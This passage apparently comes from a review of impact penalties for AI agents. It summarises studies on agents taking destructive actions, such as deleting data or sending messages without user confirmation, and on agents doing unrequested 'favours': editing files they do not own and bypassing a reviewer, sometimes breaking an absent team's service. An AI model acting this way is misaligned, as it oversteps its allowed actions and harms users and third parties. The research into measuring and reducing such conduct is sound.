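- A "destructive" tool makes a change that the agent can't take back, such as deleting data or paying for an order.

Sending an email counts as destructive, because the agent can't make the recipients forget what they read. Here the designers label the tool as destructive themselves, whereas a relative reachability measure would require comparing the states the agent can reach. A program then replays the agent's actions and checks them against a few rules. The agent must get the user's confirmation before any destructive action, read the relevant information before it changes anything, and avoid repeating actions such as creating the same meeting twice.

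Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models on examples that had passed these checks. One model, Qwen3-4B, completed 53% of tasks of familiar kinds before training and 99% after. Its completion rate rose from 52% to 81% on a harder set with new kinds of task, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools it had never seen. Before training, the model had deleted something or sent a message without confirmation 94 times in the test on familiar kinds of task.

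The trained models asked for confirmation less reliably when they used unfamiliar tools. They normally saw a tool's name, description and inputs but not its label, so they had learned to associate confirmation with particular names. Adding the labels to the descriptions helped only a little. Training the models to avoid specific bad actions worked no better than training them on good examples alone. This tested penalties on written examples, not an impact penalty, but it suggests that designers can sometimes teach caution more easily by demonstrating it than by penalizing bad actions.

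*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the AUP formula to language-model agents by replacing its Q-values with scores from a group of separate evaluators.

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested a penalty for harming others. Two agents with separate tasks worked on the same software project. One often needed a change to a file the other owned, and was supposed to request it through a reviewer. When the reviewer was unavailable, the file's owner often made the change anyway, which the researchers call a favour. In some tasks, the obvious change would break an absent third team's service, although there was always a safe alternative.

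The researchers ran 200 of these risky tasks under each of four conditions, using one OpenAI model. Without intervention, the owner did a favour in 77.5% of tasks, and 43.9% of those favours harmed the absent team. With the penalty, the figures fell to 70.5% and 24.1%. In the other two conditions, the researchers reported errors to the agents after a change had broken something, either listing the files the agents had edited or identifying the exact code responsible. The table converts the percentages into numbers of tasks.

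| Condition | Favours | Harmful favours | Tasks completed by the agent that needed help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 155 | 68 | 155 |
| Penalty for harm | 141 | 34 | 141 |
| List of edited files | 165 | 42 | 166 |
| Exact cause of the error | 174 | 36 | 167 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, but the agents that needed help completed 14 fewer tasks. Reporting the exact cause prevented almost as much harm, and those agents completed 12 more tasks than with no intervention. The difference between 34 and 36 harmful favours is too small to show which method is safer.

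This penalty is also much narrower than the one Armstrong and Levinstein wanted, because the researchers knew in advance whom the agents might harm and had written tests to detect that harm.

Choudhury and colleagues also tried giving the agents explicit rules. In a separate set of tasks, some of them harmless, the owner did a favour 86% of the time without these rules. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer reduced this only to 61%, because owners still saw the requests in a shared channel and volunteered to help. Telling them to edit only what their own task required stopped the favours completely, but agents that depended on someone else's files then had almost no way to finish their work while the reviewer was away.
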